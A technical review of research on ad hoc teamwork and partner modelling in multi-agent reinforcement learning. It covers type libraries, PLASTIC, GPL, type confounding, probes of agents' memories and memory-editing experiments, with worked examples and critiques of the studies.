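An agent can still complete its task when no type in its library matches its partner. Suppose the partner alternates left, right, left, right, and the task ends once both make the same move in the same round. One type in the library always plays right, and the other repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right in the second round, so the agent finishes by then. If the library instead contained only a type that alternates right, left, right, left, the agent would choose the wrong move in every round and never finish.

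Albrecht and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks that give a reward only on completion. They compare an agent that uses the library with one that always knows the partner's type. The first agent does as well as the second if the situations in the game can be grouped so that both agents move between groups with the same probabilities, and situations where the task is complete are grouped only with each other. A designer can check this condition with standard verification software, but only if they know the partner's real types.

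Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test for detecting a bad library of types during play. The agent takes a type and simulates the actions it might have chosen at each point in the match so far. It scores how well these actions fit the type's predictions, and repeats this many times to learn how much the scores vary by chance. It then scores the partner's real actions in the same way. If the real score would be very unusual for a partner of this type, the agent rejects the type and can fall back on a cautious strategy or construct new types. They report that the test is accurate and needs little computation.

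### PLASTIC

HBA's lookahead takes exponentially more computation as it covers more steps, which makes it impractical in a game like soccer. In *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, Barrett and Stone (2015) use a two-stage algorithm called PLASTIC-Policy to avoid planning during the match.

Before the match, the agent practises with several known teams. For each team, it learns a policy through reinforcement learning and stores examples of how the game changed from one moment to the next. During the match, the agent has to work out which of these teams its new teammates most resemble. For each known team, it finds the stored situation closest to the present one and compares what happened next in that example with what happens next in the current match. The more similar the two are, the higher the probability $p$ it gives to the new team's behaviour under its model of that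 known team.

Barrett and Stone's agent multiplies each old team's weight by $1 - 0.1(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the team's model gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights. They chose this rule over Bayes' rule, under which one badly wrong prediction could rule out a team that is otherwise a good match. With their rule, a team whose model gave no chance to what happened loses only 10% of its weight before rescaling. However, the agent learns more slowly than it would with Bayes' rule. If two models start with equal weight, and one gives every observation a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1, Bayes' rule makes the better model nine times as likely as the other after one observation, while their rule takes about 26 observations.

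The agent then follows the policy it learned for the most likely team and, unlike HBA, ignores the other possibilities. In the StarCraft example with the rusher and the bluffer, an agent that put the chance of a rusher at 40% would treat its opponent as a bluffer and expand, which wins 50% of the time, whereas defending would win 56%.

Barrett and Stone tested PLASTIC-Policy in half-field offense, a simulated soccer task in which attackers have 50 seconds to score. One version has two attackers against two defenders, and the other has four against five. The agent's teammates came from seven existing programs, six of them from the top eight entrants in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league. The programs' developers had not designed them to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, which makes them a better test than partners built by the experimenters.

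In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues combine PLASTIC-Policy with a version called PLASTIC-Model, which learns models of its earlier teammates and uses them to plan. They tested the approach with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game, as well as the seven soccer teams. PLASTIC assumes that new teammates resemble old ones. The researchers did nothing to ensure this, but they report that PLASTIC still found enough similarities to adapt quickly.

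All the teammates in these experiments shared the agent's goals, so PLASTIC had no differences in goals to detect. Barrett and colleagues also define knowing a teammate purely in terms of behaviour. They compare the agent's predicted probabilities for a teammate's actions with the true ones. The score is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if the agent does no better than giving every action equal probability, and negative if it does worse.

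### Estimates that a network learns

Writing a library by hand takes work, and researchers have found several alternatives. Mirsky and colleagues describe libraries built from programs students wrote for an assignment, from recorded data, and from populations of agents trained to behave differently from one another. Other systems use a neural network to identify the kind of opponent.

AATEAM (Chen and colleagues, 2020) is an intermediate case. It has a fixed set of types, but it trains a separate attention network for each one on stored experience. An attention network learns which parts of a sequence matter most for its output. PLASTIC-Policy compares one change in the game at a time, while AATEAM's networks process a longer stretch of play, so they can use evidence that only shows up over several moves. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork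 with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, point out that AATEAM relies on responses prepared in advance for its fixed types. A partner unlike any of these types gets a response prepared for one of them anyway.

Graph-based policy learning, or GPL, does away with the list. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, designed it for teams whose members come and go during the task. It has three parts:

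- An LSTM follows each teammate's behaviour and summarises it in a vector, which serves as the teammate's type.
- A second network uses the vectors to predict each teammate's next action.
- A third estimates the value of every combination of actions the team could take.

The second and third parts are graph neural networks, which treat each teammate as a node in a graph, so they can handle a team of any size.

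To choose an action, GPL averages the value of each combination over the actions it expects from its teammates:

$$\bar{Q}(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \hat{\pi}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

where $s$ is the current situation together with the type vectors, and $\hat{\pi}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ is the predicted probability that the teammates take the actions $a_{-i}$. This is close to HBA's calculation, with the type vectors in place of the sum over a library.

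Training adjusts the vectors to reduce two errors, without specifying what the vectors should represent. The action-prediction loss is high when the network gave a low probability to what a teammate did. The value loss is high when the estimated value of the team's actions differs from the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next situation. The value loss can make the vector useful for predicting a teammate's later actions, since those actions affect the agent's return.

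Rahman and colleagues report that GPL achieved significantly higher returns than standard reinforcement learning methods, including when teammates joined and left in patterns not seen in training. They attribute the improvement to the graph networks and to estimating the value of joint actions, which let the agent learn how its teammates' actions affected it. In further experiments, the agent also learned useful behaviour from its teammates.

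They then extended GPL to games the agent can only partly see, and compared several ways of estimating the rest. One used a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the hidden situation and discards those that fit the observations badly. Others used autoencoders, networks that learn to compress information and reconstruct it. The particle filter was significantly better at representing which unseen teammates were present. But the autoencoders represented the state of the game and the teammates' actions more accurately, and agents using them earned more reward and generalised better to teammates they had not met before.

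LIAM, published by Papoudakis and colleagues in 2021, uses a similar reconstruction to model the partner. During training, an encoder turns the agent's local observations into a vector, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the partner's trajectory from it. The agent's policy also receives the vector as an input. In a real match, the agent has only its own observations, but the encoder has learned to extract information about the partner from them. According to Xing and colleagues, partners who behave similarly get vectors that are close together. This helps when a new partner resembles an old one, because the policy will respond to both similarly.

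### Type confounding

An agent can identify its partner's type correctly and still respond badly. Xing and colleagues say one cause is which individuals the agent meets in training. Their example is a pet-boarding shop whose owner, Alice, has two ways of looking after cats. Of 1,000 customers whose cats were looked after the first way, 600 were satisfied, compared with 500 of 1,000 for the second. She concludes that the first way is better for cats, but when she separates kittens from adults, the second turns out to be better for both.

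The following invented breakdown shows how this can happen.

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Kittens | 560 of 800 satisfied (70%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Adults | 40 of 200 (20%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) |
| All cats | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Kittens are easier to please, and most of them got the first treatment. The treatment looks good because of the cats that received it.

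Xing and colleagues call this *type confounding*. In ad hoc teamwork, the cats are the individual partners and the treatments are the agent's policies. The agent adapts its policy to its partners, so some partners will appear more often with one policy than with another. If those partners are also easier to work with, the agent overestimates how well that policy works. More training data of the same kind doesn't help, because the imbalance remains.

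The remedy is to ask how well each policy would do if it met the same mix of partners. For a policy $\pi$ and type $\theta$, this is

$$P(y^* \mid do(\pi), \theta) = \sum_{n} P(y^* \mid \pi, n)\, P(n \mid \theta)$$

where $y^*$ is the best possible outcome, $n$ is an individual partner, and $do(\pi)$ means that the policy is set from outside instead of being adapted to the partner. In the table, half of all the cats are kittens. With that mix, the first treatment would satisfy 45% of customers and the second about 61%.

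Xing and colleagues' system, CTCAT, approximates this by weighting training interactions so that the partners within a type have the influence they would have in an unbiased mix. They report that it withstands type confounding in standard ad hoc teamwork tasks and in more realistic scenarios. Their analysis assumes that the partner's identity is the only source of confounding and that the trainer can always observe it. These assumptions are easier to meet with stored policies than with people. CTCAT also leaves the types unchanged, so an agent using it still responds to kittens and adults in the same way, even if they need different responses.

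### What the estimates have to predict

The systems differ in how they represent a partner, but the standards for a good estimate are similar.

| System | Estimate of the partner | What the estimate has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| HBA | A probability for each program in a library | The partner's next action |
| PLASTIC-Policy | A weight for each team met before | How the game changes from one moment to the next |
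| GPL | A vector for each teammate | The teammates' next actions and the agent's own return |
| LIAM | A vector computed from the agent's own observations | The partner's trajectory |

None of these standards requires an agent to tell the earlier opponents A and C apart while the game stays the same. GPL's value loss trains it to do more than predict actions, but the value is the agent's own. Other ad hoc teamwork methods infer a partner's task or goal directly, but their designers have to supply a set of possibilities.

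An estimate of a partner's behaviour can still predict what the partner will do in a new situation if the behaviour is described in the right terms. One of HBA's foraging types goes to the nearest food it can lift. Because the programmer wrote this rule in terms of food, if an experimenter moves all the food during a match, the type immediately predicts a new route, as an estimate of the partner's goal would. PLASTIC-Policy has only its stored examples, and if none resembles the new layout, the closest one may be a poor guide.

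The predictions GPL and LIAM would make depend on how varied their training was, as in the predator-prey example. Neither system's loss directly requires it to infer a partner's goal, but if partners with different goals move through enough different layouts, a network may have to represent something very like a goal to predict where they will go.

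## Reading the type from the memory of trained agents

An agent that learns from reward alone has no library of types and no separate loss for predicting its partner. If it estimates types anyway, researchers have to find the estimate in the numbers its network computes. Liu and colleagues looked for it in agents that play competitive games, including one game simple enough to compare the result with an exact Bayesian answer. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for it in agents that make soup with partners of different abilities.

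### Training against every mixture

Liu and colleagues' method, simplex-NeuPL, builds a population of up to eight policies. Each policy after the first learns the best response to a mixture of the earlier ones. The method sets the proportions of this mixture by treating the choice of policy as a game and solving for a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, no rival choosing from the same policies can beat the equilibrium mixture on average. A single neural network plays all the policies. One of its inputs is the proportions of the opponent mixture it should prepare for, and changing them changes how it plays.

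With three policies in the population, every mixture corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners are the policies themselves, the centre is an equal mixture, and a point near one corner is a mixture in which that policy is the most common. Four policies give a tetrahedron, and the general shape, for any number of policies, is called a simplex. The corners of Liu and colleagues' *population simplex* are the policies in the agent's own population.

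Earlier methods of this kind learn best responses to only a few mixtures of opponents, one for each new policy. Simplex-NeuPL also trains on random mixtures. In a fixed share of training matches, the trainer picks a random point in the simplex of possible mixtures, draws an opponent in those proportions, and gives the network the proportions but not the opponent's identity. If the mixture is 70% A, 20% B and 10% C, the agent starts the match with those proportions as its prior and has to work out from play which opponent it faces. Because the mixture varies between these matches, the agent trains with many different priors.

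The random mixtures improved the agent's play against unfamiliar opponents in running-with-scissors, the more complex of the two games Liu and colleagues used. But training on random mixtures alone worked badly. Liu and colleagues suspect that this left too few matches for learning the strategically important policies.

To find out whether the network identified its opponent, Liu and colleagues attached a *readout*, a small probe network that takes in the agent's summary of the match so far, along with the stated proportions, and returns a probability for each policy in the population. The readout trains alongside the agent and learns from the true identity of each opponent. When a neural network makes an error, training sends a correction, called a gradient, backwards through every layer that contributed to it. The readout's corrections would have reached the agent and taught it to store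 opponents' identities, which could have spoiled the experiment. Liu and colleagues therefore blocked the gradient where the readout joins the agent, so that the readout's errors changed only the readout.

### Five-card goofspiel

The simpler game was goofspiel, a two-player bidding game. In Liu and colleagues' version, each player holds five bid cards, and the two compete for five point cards, which appear from highest to lowest. Both players bid on each point card, and the higher bid wins it. A player sees who won each card but not what the opponent bid.

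Some strategies beat others in a cycle. If an opponent always bids the card that matches the point card, the best reply is to bid 1 for the five-point card and win each of the other cards by bidding one more than the opponent. This reply wins 10 points to 5. In Simplex-NeuPL, the first policy bids at random, the second learned to match the point card, and the third learned to give up the five-point card and take the rest.

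The exact posterior again comes from Bayes' rule. Because the opponent's bids are hidden, though, the probability that a type would produce what the agent has seen has to allow for every order in which the opponent might have played its cards. In slightly simplified notation, this probability is

$$P(o \mid \theta) = \sum_{a'} \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(a'_k \mid o'_k)\,P(w_k \mid a_k, a'_k)$$

Here $o$ is everything the agent has seen, and $a'$ is one possible order of the opponent's bids. The term $\pi_\theta(a'_k \mid o'_k)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ would make the $k$-th of those bids, given what the opponent had seen by then. The last factor is 1 if the agent's bid $a_k$ and the hidden bid $a'_k$ would produce the observed result $w_k$, and 0 otherwise. There are only 5! = 120 orders, so a computer can sum over all of them.

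For example, suppose the opponent is equally likely to be a random bidder, a matcher or a player who gives up the top card. The agent bids 3 for the first card and wins it, so the opponent must have bid 1 or 2. A random bidder bids 1 or 2 with probability 0.4, a matcher never does, and the third player always does. The posterior is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, for the random bidder, zero for the matcher and about 0.71 for the third player.

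Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the readout and the exact posterior gave to the true opponent after each turn. Before the first bid, the readout reproduced the prior. As the match went on, its estimate rose with the exact posterior and stayed close to it. They also told an *uninformed* agent that all opponents were equally likely, even when this was false. Its readout started from equal probabilities but soon caught up with that of the *informed* agent, which had the true proportions.

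The agreement before the first bid is not evidence about the agent, because the readout receives the prior directly. The later agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The goofspiel agent has no recurrent memory. At every turn it receives the full history of the match, which contains everything needed to compute the posterior, and ordinary network layers turn this history into the summary given to the readout. The readout has several layers of its own and is trained on the correct answers, so if the agent's layers pass the history on more or less intact, the readout could learn to do the inference itself.

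Liu and colleagues do not report running the same readout on an untrained agent or directly on the history. These comparisons would show how much the trained agent contributed to the result. The untrained-agent comparison seems especially worthwhile because Mikulik and colleagues could often recover optimal memory states from networks with random weights.

The agent's results in the game don't depend on the readout. Liu and colleagues drew mixtures that ranged from nearly certain to nearly equal, had the agents play matches against each, and compared their average returns with that of an exact best response. The informed agent came close to the best response throughout. The uninformed agent did markedly worse, although the gap narrowed as the true mixtures became closer to equal.

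Both agents soon identified the opponent, yet the uninformed one earned less. One likely reason is that the most valuable cards come first. The cards are worth 5 down to 1, so the first two bids settle 9 of the 15 points, and an agent that starts with the wrong prior corrects it too late. The returns are therefore strong evidence that the informed agent uses the proportions it is told. They are weaker evidence that it uses what it learns during the match, though a policy that ignored this information would probably earn less than the exact best response, which uses it.

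### Unfamiliar opponents in running-with-scissors

In running-with-scissors, two players collect rocks, papers and scissors on a map, and each sees only the 4×4 patch in front of them. The match ends after 500 steps or when one player tags the other, and the game compares what they have collected by the rules of rock-paper-scissors. The agent has an LSTM memory because a single view of the map reveals little about the opponent. One policy in the population watches what the opponent collects and then collects whatever beats it, and another behaves deceptively to defeat that policy.

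In running-with-scissors, the uninformed agent earned far more than a player who draws one policy at the start, with the Nash equilibrium probabilities, and keeps it. The two had performed about equally in goofspiel. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a player in running-with-scissors can watch an opponent for a while before committing to a strategy, whereas every goofspiel bid affects the score. The running-with-scissors result is better evidence than the goofspiel returns that the agent uses what it learns about its opponent, because the uninformed agent has no useful prior to rely on.

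Liu and colleagues then tested the agent on opponents it had never met. They trained a second population separately, from the same starting policy, and recorded the readout while the uninformed agent played each member. The readout can only assign probabilities to the agent's own eight policies, so they checked whether it gave higher probabilities to the ones that behaved most like the new opponent.

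They measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If two policies give the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ to the available actions, and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, then

$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policies give every action the same probability, and largest when they never choose the same action. Liu and colleagues averaged it over many situations to get a distance $D_{ij}$ between each familiar policy $i$ and each stranger $j$. They then weighted the distances by the readout's probabilities:

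$$\text{distance to stranger } j = \sum_i \hat{\sigma}_t(i)\,D_{ij}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_t(i)$ is the probability that the readout gives to policy $i$ at time $t$. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a stranger is at distances 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 from three familiar policies. With equal probabilities, the weighted distance is 0.4. If the readout moves to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance falls to 0.19.

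The weighted distance fell early in the matches, so the readout was moving towards familiar policies that acted like the unfamiliar opponent. Some policies were easy to match across the two populations, because both populations had started by developing specialists in a single resource. Their later policies had less in common. As more matches ended in a tag, the readout became less accurate at identifying opponents in the few still going.

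This result favours behavioural clustering, since similarity of action is enough to explain it. The measure compares what two policies would do after the same history, so two players who both wanted rocks but took different routes to them would count as different.

But an agent that represented an opponent's subgoals, such as collecting rocks, would also represent different rock collectors similarly. A readout that identifies the opponent's policy could not show whether the agent had represented the goal or only the movements.

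### Partners who differ in speed

Mon-Williams and colleagues used Overcooked-AI, a cooperative game in which two players share a small kitchen and score by delivering soup. They divided the work into preparing ingredients and serving, which includes fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering it. Every partner uses the same two trained networks, one for each subtask, but has to wait a number of time steps between actions. This wait can differ between subtasks, so a partner might be quick with ingredients but slow at serving, or the reverse.

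The learning agent has a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, with a memory of 128 numbers. It learns from the team's reward, with some extra reward early in training for steps such as putting onions in the pot. It has no separate objective for modelling its partner, but it has an unusual extra action that tells the partner which subtask to work on. To use this action well, the agent has to find out what the partner is good at.

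In training, the partner's waiting time for each subtask was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps. In testing, it was 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. Only 2 and 3 occur in both sets, so 4 of the 25 test combinations also occur in training. The other 21 include at least one waiting time the agent had not encountered in training.

Across five kitchen layouts, the agent delivered more soup than an agent without memory and an agent trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving its partners more time on the subtask they did faster. Mon-Williams and colleagues had to choose the agent's speed carefully to get this result. If the agent was too fast, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, and if it was too slow, it had trouble learning to play well.

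They then recorded the memory of the agent and two comparison agents over 20 matches with each of 46 partners in every layout. They trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from a weighted sum of the numbers in memory.

| Agent | Partners in training | Can it choose the partner's subtask? | Accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Many | Yes | Highest |
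| Single-partner | One | Yes | Intermediate |
| Non-influential | Many | No | Lowest |

At the start of a match, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent had not yet seen anything of its partner. The probes' accuracy then rose for all three agents, but it rose least for the agent that could not direct its partner, even though that agent had trained with the full range of speeds.

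Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling develops when an agent can do something useful with it. This fits the theory, in which an agent trained on reward learns to estimate only what changes its best action. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) makes the related argument that agents that train together often succeed by learning simple conventions that bypass memory, and that these conventions fail with a partner that doesn't adapt. The same networks can learn to use their observations if the task makes this necessary.

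One weakness of the comparison is that the non-influential agent's partner worked on one subtask for the first half and then switched to the other. Before the switch, the agent had not seen how fast the partner was at the second subtask, so no probe could have recovered that speed. This would have lowered the accuracy even if the agent remembered everything it saw.

The full agent, meanwhile, assigns subtasks according to its partner's speed. A probe could therefore predict that a partner is fast at serving just from a record that the partner has spent most of the match serving. The agent must have responded to the partner's speed at some point to produce this record, but it need not have kept an estimate of that speed. Running the same recorded matches through all three networks before probing them would remove both differences.

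### Adapting to a new partner

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner during the match. They trained an agent in matches of 600 steps. In half of these matches, the partner changed at a random time between 30% and 70% of the way through. In testing, they always switched partners at step 300, replacing one who was fast at ingredients and slow at serving with one who had the opposite abilities.

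The rate of soup production recovered after the switch in all three layouts the researchers tested. On average, the agent had its first partner spend most of the time on ingredients and its second on serving. The researchers also reduced the agent's memory states to two dimensions to plot them. After the switch, the states moved towards those recorded in matches where the partner was like the second one throughout.

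The recovery shows that the agent reacts to evidence about its partner, since no one told it that the partner had changed. But some of this reaction could depend on the state of the kitchen. If a pot of soup is ready and no one is serving it, an agent can assign the partner to serving without estimating the partner's speed. The agent without memory could have learned such a rule too, and it performed worse than the full agent in the first experiment. Memory therefore helped, though it might have helped with other parts of the job as well.

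Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which couldn't see their partner and sensed only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. The partners prepared ingredients, and the researchers varied their competence by making some of their actions random. In tests with six new partners, whose share of random actions ranged from none to all, the blind agent trained with many partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per match. A blind agent trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and one without memory delivered 1.08.

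The last figure is weak evidence of partner modelling, because a blind agent needs memory for almost everything, including keeping track of what is in the pot and what it was doing a moment ago. The comparison with the single-partner agent is more useful, since both have memory. Even so, an average score can't show whether the agent adapts to each partner or has learned, from practice with many partners, a robust routine that works fairly well with everyone. To show that it adapts, the researchers would need to compare how it behaves with good partners and with bad ones, or probe its memory as they did in the first experiment.

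### What the probes can show

The single-partner agent illustrates why an agent may not use the information a probe finds. It never needed to tell partners apart during training, yet probes could recover its partners' speeds better than they could for the non-influential agent. This is probably because its memory tracks the state of the kitchen, which depends on the partner's speed. If few onions have reached the pot after 100 steps, a memory of the pot is also evidence that the partner is slow.

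The single-partner agent is therefore a better baseline than random numbers. Probes of the full agent were more accurate than probes of the single-partner agent, and training with many partners may account for the difference.

For each combination of speeds, Mon-Williams and colleagues had 20 matches with different random starting states. They used 16 to train the probe and 4 to test it, so every partner in the test had also appeared in the training data. The probe might have found a general measure of speed in the agent's memory, or it might have learned features peculiar to these 46 partners. Training it on 40 partners and testing it on the other six would help to distinguish the two. The agent's success with new partners can't settle this, because the agent doesn't use the probe to play.

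In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed the internal states of large language models playing simple repeated games. As a control, which would have helped in goofspiel, they trained a second set of probes directly on the information in the prompt. Both sets could estimate how often the opponent chose each action, which is close to a simple count. But only the probes of the models' internal states did well at identifying the opponent's type, which in some experiments meant its payoffs. The models had therefore processed the history into a form more useful for identifying the type.

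These models also made poor use of what they had inferred. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on the beliefs they decoded would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. Unlike the agents in goofspiel or Overcooked, the models had not trained on reward against a population of opponents, so their training gave them less incentive to act on their estimates. Still, the result shows that a model may not act well on an estimate that can be decoded from it.

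In goofspiel and Overcooked, the agents' behaviour supports the probe results. The goofspiel agent earned close to the best possible return, and the Overcooked agent recovered when its partner changed. We can reasonably conclude that both agents respond to the type of the other player. But neither study shows that the agent used the information the probe found to make its decisions. The agent could be acting on a different pattern in its memory that the probe did not detect.

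Even a complete connection would not show that the Overcooked agent attributes goals, because speed is an ability, and an agent could know exactly how fast its partner works without knowing what the partner is working for. The agent also had no need to infer goals, since every partner worked towards the same reward and the agent chose what the partner should do next. Speed still fits this report's definition of a type, because the agent needs to know it to respond well. It can also help predict what a partner will do in a new kitchen. Mon-Williams and colleagues introduce their study with theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's goals, beliefs and desires, but they measure the agent's knowledge of its partner's competence.

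### Editing the memory

Neither team edited its agents' estimates to see whether the agents would play differently, but researchers have run such tests on other networks. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes experiments on a network that predicts moves in a board game. To test whether the network used the board encoded in its internal state to predict moves, researchers altered that state so that a probe would read a different board, including boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce.

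*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes of the agent's memory could read where it planned to move and push boxes. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which examined the same kind of agent in more detail, these probes found a representation that affects what the agent does. But Sokoban has only one player, so the probes read the agent's own plan rather than an opponent's type.

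Such work is rare in games with several learning agents. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend more of it. They suggest methods such as activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one situation into another. They also warn that methods for explaining networks can make people think they understand a network when they don't.

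*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a post on a personal blog, describes an informal attempt to extend the Sokoban approach to two agents. Each agent had to reach the end of one of three corridors without knowing the other's destination, and they received a penalty for colliding. A probe was used to predict, from one agent's memory, which corridor its partner was heading for. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.344 at the start, about the level of chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step.

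During a match, the experimenter then edited the agent's memory by adding the pattern the probe associated with one corridor. If the agent relied on this pattern, it should have moved to avoid a collision in that corridor. The edit slightly changed the agent's immediate choices but hardly affected its longer-term behaviour. Only edits for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random edit of the same kind. The blog suggests that the agent may have stored the partner's destination in a different form from the one the probe found, spread across many parts of its memory.

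The probe in this experiment predicts a partner's destination, which is closer to a goal than speed is, but a high score could have a simpler explanation. On a nine-by-seven grid, a partner may be well on the way to its corridor after five steps, so a memory of its current position could be enough to predict where it will end up. The two agents also shared one network, and according to the blog, some of the information the probe reads might come from this sharing instead of from watching the partner.

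A single edit might also fail because the agent's memory recovers from it, even if the agent does use the information. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents to solve mazes and play simple video games alone. Once the agents had adapted to a task, their memories settled into repeating cycles. When the researchers disturbed an agent's memory, it soon returned to its usual cycle.

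If game-playing agents behave similarly, an edit to an agent's estimate of the opponent's type could disappear within a few steps. This might be a sign that the agent updates its estimate well, since new observations of the real opponent should correct a false belief. A researcher can look for an effect immediately after the edit, or repeat the edit at every step.

The effects of an edit can also grow. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in games with several players, one changed action alters the history that all players use to make later decisions. Its experiments therefore remove a pattern from a language model's internal state and let the game continue. Checking only the next action could miss the edit's effect on the rest of the match.

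An edit can change how an agent plays without changing its estimate of another player, so a change in play doesn't by itself show that the estimate changed. In the blog's second experiment, on an Overcooked agent, adding a pattern associated with dishes reduced the team's score by 20 points, but the experimenter couldn't tell why, and the edit may just have damaged the agent's play. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) finds internal edits that steer trained agents, including ones that play football, towards a desired behaviour. Its football experiments test whether these edits carry over to different roles and opponents, but don't involve an explicit model of the opponent.

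Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a more direct test of their own agent but leave it to future work. The agent would start a new match with the memory it had at the end of an earlier match with the same partner. If that memory contains a usable estimate of the partner, the agent should adapt faster than one that starts with an empty memory.

The test would be stronger if the researcher also tried the memory with a partner of the opposite abilities. The agent should then assign the wrong subtask at first and correct itself as it watches the partner work. A transplanted memory also contains information about the old kitchen, so the researcher would need to compare transplants from matches that had reached the same kitchen state with different partners. If the agent assigned different subtasks after these transplants, it would be using what it remembered about the partner's abilities.

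## Experiments in which the other agents pursue different goals

In a few experiments, the other agents have different goals, unlike in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen experiment, so researchers can apply the four tests for a goal estimate. The *same-goal test* varies the other agent's style while keeping its goal fixed, and the *same-style test* does the reverse. The *new-situation test* rearranges the game, and the *editing test* overwrites the estimate.

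### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) uses a game in which three agents move on a flat area and try to cover three landmarks, one each. They share a reward that is higher when every landmark has an agent close to it and lower when agents collide. Nobody assigns the landmarks, so each agent must choose one that the others leave free. The researchers recorded 4,000 matches between trained agents and used linear probes to predict, from one agent's network, which landmark each of the others would cover at the end.

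Probes on the first of the network's two hidden layers were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the second layer and on the raw observations were less accurate, so the first layer had made the information easier to read. Matiisen and colleagues call this rudimentary intention reading. They accept that it may seem far from reading people's intentions, but consider it a necessary building block.

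However, the network has no memory. At each step it receives the agent's own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, but not the other agents' velocities. Suppose a partner passes through the same spot in two matches, heading for the left landmark in one and the right landmark in the other. If the rest of the observation is also the same, the hidden layer is identical in both matches, so no probe can distinguish the two destinations. The network's design therefore makes it fail the same-style test.

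The probes also beat chance at the first time step, when the agent had seen only where everyone started. A partner that starts near a landmark will often end up there, so the probes may have picked up a prediction of the partner's final position. A linear probe can't identify the closest landmark from raw coordinates, but a hidden layer can make that information easier to extract. An untrained layer might do the same, and Matiisen and colleagues do not report results for one.

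In another test, trained agents played with two partners that always went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving one of the three landmarks free. In one training run, an agent that usually took the third landmark completed the task in 78% of matches when that landmark was free, but in only 5% when the first was free and 2% when the second was. The other two agents succeeded in 3% and 2% of matches when only the third landmark was free. With their usual partners, the three agents succeeded in 48% of matches.

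The agents failed with new partners, even though they could see them at every step, because they had trained only with each other and had settled on a division of the landmarks. This habit would also have made the probes look better than they were, because a probe can predict an agent that nearly always goes to the same landmark by giving the same answer every time. The 50% to 70% figures therefore come from agents trained with shuffling. The researchers randomised the order in which the agents appeared in one another's observations at the start of each match, so an agent could not learn what "the second partner" usually does.

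Agents trained with shuffling succeeded about as often with the fixed partners as with each other. This test resembles the same-goal test because the fixed partners cover landmarks in an unfamiliar way. However, an agent could do well by going to whichever landmark has nobody near it. Matiisen and colleagues did not try the probes on the fixed partners, move the landmarks during a match or edit the hidden layer.

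### An observer that predicts but never plays

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, gave their network, ToMnet, a record of each agent's past behaviour. ToMnet watches agents in small grid mazes and predicts what they will do, but never acts itself. It has three parts:

- The *character net* reads what an agent did in earlier mazes and summarises it in a vector called the character embedding.
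- The *mental state net* reads what the agent has done so far in the current maze.
- The *prediction net* uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the squares where it will spend its time.

The first experiment tested ToMnet on agents that had no goals. Each chose its moves with fixed probabilities, so one might nearly always go left and another nearly always up. ToMnet's predictions came close to those of an ideal Bayesian observer, and its embeddings grouped the agents by the moves they had made most often. This is behavioural clustering, and these agents differed only in their move probabilities.

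The next agents pursued goals in mazes that each contained four objects. Taking an object earned a reward and ended the episode. Every agent had its own fixed rewards, usually concentrated on one favourite object, and received a small penalty for each step. These agents planned their routes perfectly. ToMnet used an agent's behaviour in one maze to predict its behaviour in another, with different walls and object positions. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the embedding to two numbers, the embeddings of agents with the same favourite object formed visible groups. This happened even when ToMnet learned to predict only the next action.

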